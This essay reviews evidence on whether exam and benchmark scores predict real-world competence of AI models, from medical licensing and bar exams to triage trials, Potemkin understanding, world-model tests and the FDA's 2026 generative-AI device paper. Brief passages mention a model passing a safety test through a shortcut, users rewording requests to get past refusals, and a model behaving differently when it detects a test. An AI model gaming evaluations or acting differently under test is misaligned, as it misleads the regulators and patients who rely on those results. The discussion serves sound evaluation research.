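Researchers have tested whether doctors' medical licensing exam scores predict patient deaths. Norcini and colleagues studied 196,881 hospitalisations in Pennsylvania and found that each standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) increase in a doctor's average USMLE score was associated with 5.51% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from the same source with a method that separates differences between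 doctors from differences between hospitals. In their sample of 150,907 patients and 1,744 doctors, the reduction was 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 11%.

The effect is modest. About 2.7% of the patients died, so a 6% reduction in the odds means roughly 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. After adjustment for exam scores and other factors, patients of foreign-trained doctors had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of US graduates, so the exam does not measure everything that affects patients' survival. The researchers worked within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to run the USMLE.

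Still, other studies also found that scores carry some information. An earlier study by Norcini's group found higher mortality among the patients of foreign-trained doctors who had scored poorly about a decade before. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked low marks in two postgraduate exams to later disciplinary sanctions.

But the American studies compared practising doctors with one another. All of them had gone through medical school and supervised training, and could talk to a patient, so the studies can't show how a candidate with only the score would perform. There is no reason to believe that a model scoring three standard deviations above the average doctor would cut the odds of death by about 17%, as it would if the 6% figure applied to AI.

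### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and advertised a score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Katz and colleagues, who ran the simulation, gave GPT-4 200 multiple-choice questions, six essay questions and two longer tasks that involved drafting legal memos. It got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 68% for the average student and 49.2% for ChatGPT, the best earlier model. Its total of about 297 out of 400 was enough to pass in every state that uses the exam.

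Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted the multiple-choice result but not the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% overall. That ranking seemed to come from a February exam in Illinois, and most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. GPT-4 scored at about the 68th percentile among July candidates, about the 62nd among first-time candidates, and slightly below the median among those who passed. On the essays alone, it beat only about 15% of those who passed.

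The correction matters less for licensing than for advertising, since licensing bodies use the pass mark, not the percentile. Martínez also questioned how Katz and colleagues had graded the essays, but GPT-4 would still have met a pass mark of 270 unless the grading had inflated its score by more than 28 points.

His doubts about the exam itself are more relevant to a regulator. The exam covers general legal principles instead of the law of any particular state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions in their work. People also sit the exam from memory, while GPT-4 was trained on so much text that it was effectively taking an open-book exam.

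### From a pass to a perfect score

AI systems have also passed medical exams. Early studies, such as Liévin, Hother and colleagues' *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2024), tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on questions from medical licensing exams. In 2023 Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4 exceeded the USMLE pass mark, according to *Comparing and assessing four AI chatbots' competence in economics*. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam. In September 2026 Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, became the first to score 100% on MedQA, the most widely used set of medical exam questions, as Bruce reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026).

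In a test by the legal research company Descrybe, its own product answered all 200 bar exam questions correctly, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each missed between 13 and 23, according to Ambrogi's *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches 'Legal Reasoning' Tool* (2026). Professors at the University of Maryland's law school gave OpenAI's o3 grades from A+ to B on their own final exams. GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better a year later, as the ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports.

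Scores this high rule out some possibilities, such as the model being ignorant of basic medicine, but they don't establish whether it reaches its answers the way a person would.

### Do models find the same questions hard?

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Of the 12 combinations of model, settings and prompt tested, the best combination got 94.8% right. Always choosing the longest answer scored only 34.6%, so a shortcut that crude can't explain the result.

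For each question, García-Hidalgo also compared the share of human candidates who got it right with the share of the 12 model set-ups that did. The correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for people and models. A weaker correlation was expected because all 12 set-ups got the same four-fifths of the questions right, so those questions did not differ in difficulty for the models. But a simulation that treated the models as simply stronger human candidates predicted 0.63. So the models had a somewhat different pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and a model that scores 94.8% may not have the same abilities as a human with that score. The study covers only two model families and one year's exams.

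In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 usable questions. The medical content stayed the same, so a model that derived its answer from the patient's details should have chosen the new option when the original answer was no longer listed.

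| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

The altered questions are also harder, so the drop is weaker evidence than Bedi and colleagues suggest that models match patterns instead of reasoning. On an ordinary question, a candidate only has to find the best option, but to choose "None of the other answers" they must be confident that every other option is wrong. Good human candidates would probably lose marks too, but the study included no people for comparison.

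The differences between models are harder to explain away. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o started 7 points apart and ended 35 points apart, so the original exam scores did not show how differently a small change would affect the two models. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, held up best. But *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, which tested eight models with other changes to the multiple-choice format, found some cases in which reasoning made the results worse. It also found inconsistent answers, especially from smaller models. All the models in both studies are now old, and neither study shows how current ones would do.

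### The Oxford trial

Models receive exam questions directly, whether or not the questions have been altered. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a member of the public consults the model about a medical problem.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone at home with symptoms and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might involve. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions behind their choice. Each group produced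 600 answers.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group compared with people using the models | better | no significant difference |

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, partly because users left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, users often left it out of their answers. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and users were little better than chance at picking the correct ones.

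The models themselves caused some of the failures. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% is the trial's most quoted result, but it may exaggerate the problem. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favours longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing a response avoids this complication because everyone picks one of five options, and there the gap was about 12 points or more. The models alone chose the right response only 56.3% of the time, so much of the shortfall existed before users were involved.

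Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models mostly scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark for people, but these scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while its users scored below 20%.

The participants weren't really ill, and the models date from 2024. One of the researchers responds in *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written for Gavi, that studies of newer models in triage suggest the same problems remain. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* offers some support for this. It tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, and the best scored 78%, but newer models were not better overall. However, the study had no human users, so it can't show whether people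 now benefit more from the models than they did in 2024.

### Why a pass means less for a model

An exam can test a small part of a job if people who can do that part can usually do the rest. People sit board exams at the end of medical school, so a pass usually implies training the exam never tested, as Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*. A new doctor who can say what a subarachnoid haemorrhage looks like has nearly always learnt to ask a patient when the headache began. Examiners rarely need to check this separately for doctors, but they do need to check it for a model.

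Exam questions don't test whether a candidate can take a history, because they present the relevant facts already collected and in order. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the diagnosis they finally accepted from the referral letter and history alone in 66 cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests that models may be weak at taking histories because training them to continue the text in front of them doesn't teach them to notice what is missing from it.

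In tests that include this part of the work, models do well on some abilities and poorly on others. On *PSEBench* (2026), which tests models on sorting reports of patient safety incidents, some open models gave the right verdict in roughly 75% to 85% of cases but were much worse at detecting that a report lacked necessary information, with scores as low as 36.5%. *MentalHospital* (2026) put 12 models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts through simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models were rated above the experts for the appropriateness of their treatment but below them for how they conducted the interview. A trainee who recommended treatment better than an expert but couldn't run an interview would be very unusual. On objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 points.

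An exam is still an easy way to reject an unfit system. A model that doesn't know the standard treatment for a heart attack shouldn't advise patients, however well it asks questions. But it is a mistake to treat a pass as a substitute for education, supervised practice and professional discipline, and proposals to license AI systems themselves face the same difficulty.

### Better task tests

A defender of the competence-only view can accept all of this and say that regulators should test more of the job. In the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues found the problem by watching people use GPT-4o, without having to decide whether it understood what a haemorrhage was. They recommend tests with human users before any public deployment in healthcare.

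Writing a better test is hard, as the argument over ChatGPT Health's triage shows. The finding that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies rests on four patient descriptions, each in 16 versions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the exam-style format was partly to blame, because the product had to pick a letter from A to D and was not allowed to ask questions. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health, so they tested other models. On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

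On the original study's own cases, though, free answers did slightly worse than the exam format, at 78.7% against 81.8%. On the four emergencies, six models under-triaged 17% of the time in the exam format and 50% in free text. In every one of those free-text errors, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency. Many of the free-text answers also told the patient to go to hospital if some further symptom was present, and a test that ends after one message can't score what would have happened next. A regulator who wants a single error rate therefore has to decide first which kinds of answer to count as errors.

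Bean and colleagues also tested whole conversations with simulated patients, replacing each human participant with a language model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than the human participants did, and their results for each scenario didn't predict which conditions real people would miss.

Tests with real people needn't be very expensive. The Oxford researchers paid participants £2.25 each, about £3,000 in all, and collected their data in under eight weeks. A developer could afford to repeat that for every major model. Deciding what to include is harder, because human licensing has never needed a complete list of what a doctor must be able to do. Examiners rely on knowing which abilities go together in people. For AI systems, that knowledge has to come from experiments, including some to find out which questions can represent a whole concept.

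## Experiments in which models pass a test and fail in use

Teachers often judge whether a student understands a concept from the answers to a few questions. A student who can state the rule for a haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, can nearly always recognise and write one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference is safe for people and tests whether it is safe for models. If it isn't, evidence about whether a model grasps a concept might predict failures that an ordinary competence test misses.

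### Potemkin understanding

An examiner can test whether someone understands haiku without asking every possible question, because people misunderstand the concept in only a few ways, and they do so consistently. Someone who believes the middle line has eight syllables will get all his haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each relevant string, such as a poem or a proposed definition, as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f\**, is correct. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that people can answer entirely correctly only if they hold *f\**, given the interpretations people actually have. But a model might answer every keystone question correctly and still depart from *f\** elsewhere, in ways that no person would. This is Potemkin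 understanding, named after fake villages that were only façades.

A keystone for people therefore works for models if models misread concepts in the same ways as people. Strictly, it is enough that any misreading a model might have would make it fail the keystone. Examiners could in principle write keystones for models, but they would first have to find out how models misread concepts.

In the experiment, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models then had to classify examples of each concept, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The Potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on those questions to make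 a score of 1 mean chance performance.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong | Lowest and highest rate for one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47–0.66 |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23–0.62 |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29–0.52 |

The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when it had to produce one, it wrote words that didn't rhyme. It then correctly classified them as not rhyming.

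A second test measured incoherence by having each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, say which it was. On the same doubled scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini scored 0.03, so o3-mini nearly always agreed with itself. In a third test, the models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded their own answers. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on this test, with a Potemkin rate of 0.66 against 0.46. The reversed order suggests that the two tests don't both measure how firmly a model holds a concept. Some of the errors also look human. One model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked its own answer wrong, and many people who know what a cousin is might make the same mistake.

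The study's weak point is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that a person who understood the concepts wouldn't fail in these ways, but they report no human scores on the same tasks. Human errors may also be less regular than the keystone argument assumes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 70 people answered everyday reasoning questions, such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali if he faces it and then turns right. When they were later given the questions they had got wrong again, their second answers were only moderately consistent with their first, whereas someone with a fixed misconception would have repeated the mistake.

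The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on the rates, though, and the Spanish exam study gave a separate reason to think that models and people find different questions hard.

### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

A model can pass a large, realistic test, as well as a small one such as defining a term, without having learnt what its success seems to imply. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan, without giving them a map. Given a new pair of places, the networks produced a valid route 96% to 99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases.

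One common way to check whether a model has an internal map is to see whether each turn it gives is legal. Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect 4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, to explain why this check is weak. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are hardly ever full.

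The researchers' better test brought a network to the same intersection by two different routes, with the same destination. A network with a coherent map should accept the same onward routes in both cases. They also created detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
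| Same-intersection test (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | at least 99% |
| Valid routes, 50% chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of routes. The fall from 99% to 69% suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the route fail.

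The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by a network's directions. It had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. But the map came from the network trained on random routes, which coped best with detours, so an incoherent map doesn't guarantee failure in use. The same-intersection scores were a better guide to robustness, since the network with the much higher score was also more robust.

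Those scores depend on a threshold. The researchers counted an onward route as accepted if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%, so an illegal turn could lower a network's score even if the network would almost never take it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends the work with a method that avoids such thresholds.

General-purpose language models had a similar problem. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle for three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. It scored only 0.21 on the equivalent of the same-intersection test, which uses two different sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible.

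In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million sequences of planetary positions in simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in later positions (R² > 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to *m₁m₂/r²*, where *m₁* and *m₂* are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them.

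The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted the network's force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force varied with cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), so gravity did not depend on distance. A comparison program that had the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Kepler also predicted orbits without a theory of force, and his predictions were very good. Whether the network failed in use depends on what it is used for. A regulator could reasonably allow it to forecast where a planet will be, but its score on that task does not justify letting it calculate the forces on a spacecraft. In the board game Othello, networks whose learning followed the true state of the board more closely also did better when they had to learn something new about the board, such as which player had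 more pieces. This suggests that evidence about what a network's learning follows can help forecast its performance on a new task, although Vafa and colleagues compared only a handful of network designs.

### Humanity's First Exam

Vafa's taxi and orbit networks were small and built for research. The best commercial models still fail on simple tasks, though now much less often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, arranged in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

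The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants of the same question, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Yet all five got at least one right answer in every family of variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

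Part of the fall from about 97% to 86% is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower figure therefore needn't mean there is a gap in understanding, but a single-try score is still a poor basis for approving a model for work with several steps. If advising a patient took four such steps, the model would make at least one mistake with about one patient in nine.

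The scores also don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They aimed for tasks that a majority of people can do, which is a much lower standard than everyone getting them right every time.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 visual questions that people could solve, chosen to be hard for models. Even with three tries at each question, the best of eight models solved only 65.6%, and none exceeded 27.5% on counting. Repeating an easy question can show that a model is inconsistent, but a model that fails on every try probably lacks the ability to answer.

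### Can a benchmark work like a crash test?

A regulator could respond by adding detours and repeated questions to the test, but Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) think no such improvement will be enough. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, they argue that benchmarks can't validate the safety of AI the way crash tests validate the safety of cars, because crash tests rely on a causal theory that benchmarks lack.

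A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because force equals mass times acceleration and the force in a slower crash is smaller. One test therefore covers many crashes that nobody has staged. No comparable theory extends a deep-learning model's test results to untested cases, because training lets the model use any correlation that helps.

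Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests from children. All the dangerous requests in the test happen to contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones do. The toy can pass by refusing any request that contains "help", a shortcut like BERT's, and then answer a child who asks for "instructions for building a bomb". From such cases they conclude that it is currently impossible to know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour.

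Testing a model on a random sample of real use can limit how high its failure rate is likely to be, even without a theory of how the model works. If a regulator draws 3,000 conversations at random from real use and finds no dangerous answer, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. Mancoridis and colleagues accept the same principle for exams, where a model that scores 95% on a random sample of questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. Medicine also relies on this principle, as doctors use general anaesthetics without a complete theory of how they work.

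Stanovsky and colleagues concede that cars and drugs involve uncertainty, but they argue that regulators can correct the theory after something goes wrong, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. They also object to testing on typical conversations because developers keep adjusting their models until they pass, and so end up with models that depend on quirks of the test. This is a serious problem for a public benchmark, but much less serious for a regulator who draws fresh cases for each decision.

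But a random sample supports predictions only while use resembles the sample. If the toy goes on sale in a country where children phrase requests differently, or an older brother looks for wordings that get past its refusals, the one-in-1,000 figure no longer applies. Rare disasters are hard to rule out even without such changes. To show in the same way that the rate is below one in a million, the regulator would need about three million conversations without a dangerous answer. A causal theory would help most with changes in use and rare disasters.

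Stanovsky and colleagues propose sorting uses into two tiers. A human must oversee and answer for every decision in uses where a malfunction would be too dangerous, such as medical devices or border control, however well the system scores. Products with acceptable risk, such as games and spam filters, would carry a warning label. Regulators would ignore what is inside the model, since research on its internals can't yet provide guarantees. The first tier depends on the human overseer catching the system's errors. Stanovsky and colleagues worry about overseers who approve everything, so a regulator would have to test the overseer and the system together.

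### What evidence from inside a model can show

Better predictions would be enough for a regulator, even if they fell short of guarantees. Millière argues for studying mechanisms partly because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming for it, as companies do with benchmark scores.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss a small network that learnt to add on a clock face with 113 hours. (On an ordinary clock, 9 + 5 = 2.) At first it memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers switched off different parts of the network at different stages and found that, before the jump, it had already formed a general method that treats numbers as rotations around a circle. The score rose as training removed the memorised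 answers. Examining the network could therefore have predicted its success while its test score was still low.

Othello-GPT learnt Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. Researchers found patterns inside the model that matched the contents of each square. When they altered a pattern, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, so the patterns helped cause its output. Near the end of a game it seemed to rely on them less, possibly because cruder rules were enough by then.

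Evidence of understanding can also mislead. Researchers trained one version of Othello-GPT on championship games and another on random ones. The championship version's choice of move depended on squares all over the board. Beckmann and Queloz connect this with a grasp of how a system's parts depend on one another. But when Vafa and colleagues gave both versions the Othello equivalent of detours, the championship version failed immediately, while the version trained on random games still played almost perfectly.

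The taxi networks show the limits of probes, simple programs that try to read a fact off a network's internal activity. A probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time, even in the network that performed so badly with a 1% chance of detours. A network can contain information without using it properly, so it matters whether researchers have altered the internal pattern and seen the output change.

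*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether causal evidence of this kind predicts errors in new conditions. In one task, the model Llama-3-8B had to say whether a price lay between two limits. Earlier work had identified the steps by which the model solved it, such as checking the price against each limit. For each new question, the researchers copied the internal result of a step into the model while it processed an old question it had answered correctly. If the output changed as expected from that step's role, they took this as a sign that the model was using its usual method and that its new answer was right.

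The researchers compared the causal method with others, including an ordinary probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They again measured AUC, here the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. On familiar questions, the probe scored 0.955 and the causal method 0.907. When the researchers changed the currency format, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, the probe fell to 0.627 and the causal method only to 0.856. The causal method scored highest on eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

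This is evidence that knowing how a model succeeds can help predict when it will fail. But it comes mostly from one small model, and the advantage was clearest on tasks whose steps researchers already knew. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, Huang and colleagues report that causal methods did no better than the model's own confidence, probably because the questions share little except their format. Triage is more like MMLU than like comparing two prices. Nobody has a list of the internal steps a model takes to decide that a headache is an emergency, so a regulator couldn't yet ask for this kind of evidence about a triage assistant.

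### Broader tests or an account of why the system works

Defenders of competence tests can reply, as they did over BERT's shortcut, that the answer is a broader test. Researchers found all the failures above by testing behaviour. They gave the taxi network a detour, asked GPT-4o to write a rhyme and repeated an easy question to a model. The same-intersection test uses only a network's outputs, and it exposed a problem that the probe had missed. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announces, along with the benchmark, a public hackathon in which Google is inviting outsiders to help look for failures.

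Critics answer that no test can cover open-ended use. If patients differed in just 20 yes-or-no facts, there would be more than a million combinations, even without changes in wording. A regulator has to extrapolate from the tested cases, which requires some account of why the system succeeded on them. Adding more questions may not help much. When Mancoridis and colleagues required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, models that passed the longer test did only modestly better on further questions. A broader test also doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

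The critics are right about extrapolation, but the account doesn't have to come from examining the model's internals. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network with a map should treat two routes to the same corner alike, and they tested this using only the network's outputs. The idea behind the test was a claim about understanding, in the sense of having an internal model. A defender of the competence-only view can use such a test, but she can't also say that ideas about understanding played no part in it, because the researchers used them to decide what to test.

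It is still disputed whether looking inside a model improves predictions of its failures beyond what the best behavioural testing could achieve for the same money. An experiment could settle this. Two teams with equal budgets would study several current models with similar scores on a broad triage test, and predict which models will fail under new conditions and on which kinds of patient. One team could use any behavioural tests it liked, and the other could also examine and alter the models' internals. Both would register their predictions before a third party chose the new conditions, perhaps a different country's patients or a newly approved drug. If the second team predicted the failures clearly better, and did so again with later models, regulators would have reason to ask for internal evidence. If it did no better, those who hold the competence-only view could safely ignore such evidence,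 at least for triage.

Huang and colleagues ran something close to a small version of this comparison, and the internal evidence did better. But the only behavioural evidence was the model's confidence in its answers. The comparison did not include rewording each question a few times and checking whether the answer changed, which is easy and is probably what a sensible tester would try first.

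## The FDA's proposal to assess medical AI the way clinicians are assessed

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about devices built on models that generate text, images or other content. Its main idea is to judge these devices roughly as medicine judges doctors. A manufacturer would test a device on a set of competencies, confirm the results under realistic conditions, and keep checking once the device was in use. This approach is close to the competence-only view, and the FDA decides which medical devices Americans can buy.

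The FDA's paper is a discussion paper, not guidance or draft guidance. It proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it discusses. The FDA asked the public 26 questions, with comments due by 19 October 2026. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that formal policy could take years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance came years after that.

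The ideas would also apply only to software that legally counts as a medical device, and the FDA doesn't settle which products do. There is little experience to draw on. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) mentions one narrow exception, a product called UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It has a conversational language model on the outside and a fixed protocol on the inside, and a clinician supervises it. (Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, so it has a stake in the outcome.)

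### Why the FDA turned to medical training

The FDA traditionally expects a manufacturer to test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. With generative AI, the FDA says, the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A patient can type anything into a triage assistant, and two similar messages may get different answers.

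Medical schools also can't test a student on every situation she'll meet in her career, so examiners test core abilities and supervisors watch her work. The FDA cites two recent proposals to regulate AI the same way, with exams and supervised practice.

The FDA can use this procedure, but it can't trust a short test of a model for the same reason people trust a short test of a doctor. Doctors who have the tested skills tend to have related ones too, which may not be true of models.

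Random sampling can estimate a device's failure rate even when the range of possible inputs is huge, because the estimate's precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of possible conversations. But a new device has no real conversations to sample, so the manufacturer has to guess what patients will type. The FDA's plan is best understood as replacing that guess with better evidence in stages.

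### The risk grid

How much evidence a device needs would depend on its place on a grid, with one axis for how independently it acts and the other for how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing the user, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting on its own. The consequences range from limited to severe.

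Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a program that gives someone a risk score for future heart disease as non-directive, and one that tells a patient to seek emergency care as directive. Innolitics gives more of the FDA's examples. Among devices that only give advice, one that recommends hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low risk, while one that advises whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department is high risk. Among devices that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks as lower risk than one that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

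The FDA would judge an output by what it does, whatever its wording. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive, and a conversation can start with general information and drift into instructions for the patient. Devices for patients may also rank higher than devices for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot mistakes. The triage assistant would therefore be at the second level of independence and near the top for consequences.

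For such assistants, the FDA is considering both the error of sending too many people to hospital and the error of sending too few. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that sending too many wastes resources, frightens patients and may reduce their trust over time. A grid with a single score for consequences doesn't show which of the two errors is worse, so the manufacturer would still need a separate limit for each.

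Lenz compares the grid with a standard method in device safety that combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this comparison, independence stands in for probability, since fewer people can catch the errors of a more independent device. It is a rough substitute, because a supervising clinician who approves everything catches no errors, yet the grid would still place her device below one that acts alone.

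The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and model developers, supports the two axes but says nobody could place a device on them consistently. It wants objective criteria with worked examples. It also fears that if requirements jump at a boundary, manufacturers will design their products to fall just below it. These criticisms are fair. Covington adds that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

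The Chamber is less convincing when it objects to treating devices for patients as riskier by default. It argues that risk should depend on whether anything comes between the output and a clinical decision, and gives the example of a tool that collects information for a later appointment. The argument works for that tool, but when a triage assistant tells someone to stay at home, there is usually no later check.

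### Ten things to test

The first stage of evaluation is benchmarking, or testing the device outside patient care. The manufacturer would test the finished product, not just the general-purpose foundation model it is built on. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the manufacturer would choose among them based on the device's use and risk.

| Group | Element | Examples of what testers would check |
| --- | --- | --- |
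| Safety | Recognising danger | Does it escalate in time as a case gets worse? Does it reassure too easily? |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Does it keep to its limits under manipulation or in a long conversation, without refusing proper requests? |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | Is it falsely confident where evidence is disputed or out of date? |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Does it follow current guidelines and know which drugs interact? |
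| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Does it ask follow-up questions, or settle on a diagnosis too early? |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantities | Can it adjust a dose for weight and notice an implausible value? |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Can patients follow it? Does it pressure them or encourage too much trust? |
| Generalisability | Reliability | Do its answers survive rewording and repeated runs? |
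| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Does it work for different dialects and levels of literacy? |
| Agentic | Acting in several steps | Does it notice when a tool fails, and stop for human approval before doing something irreversible? |

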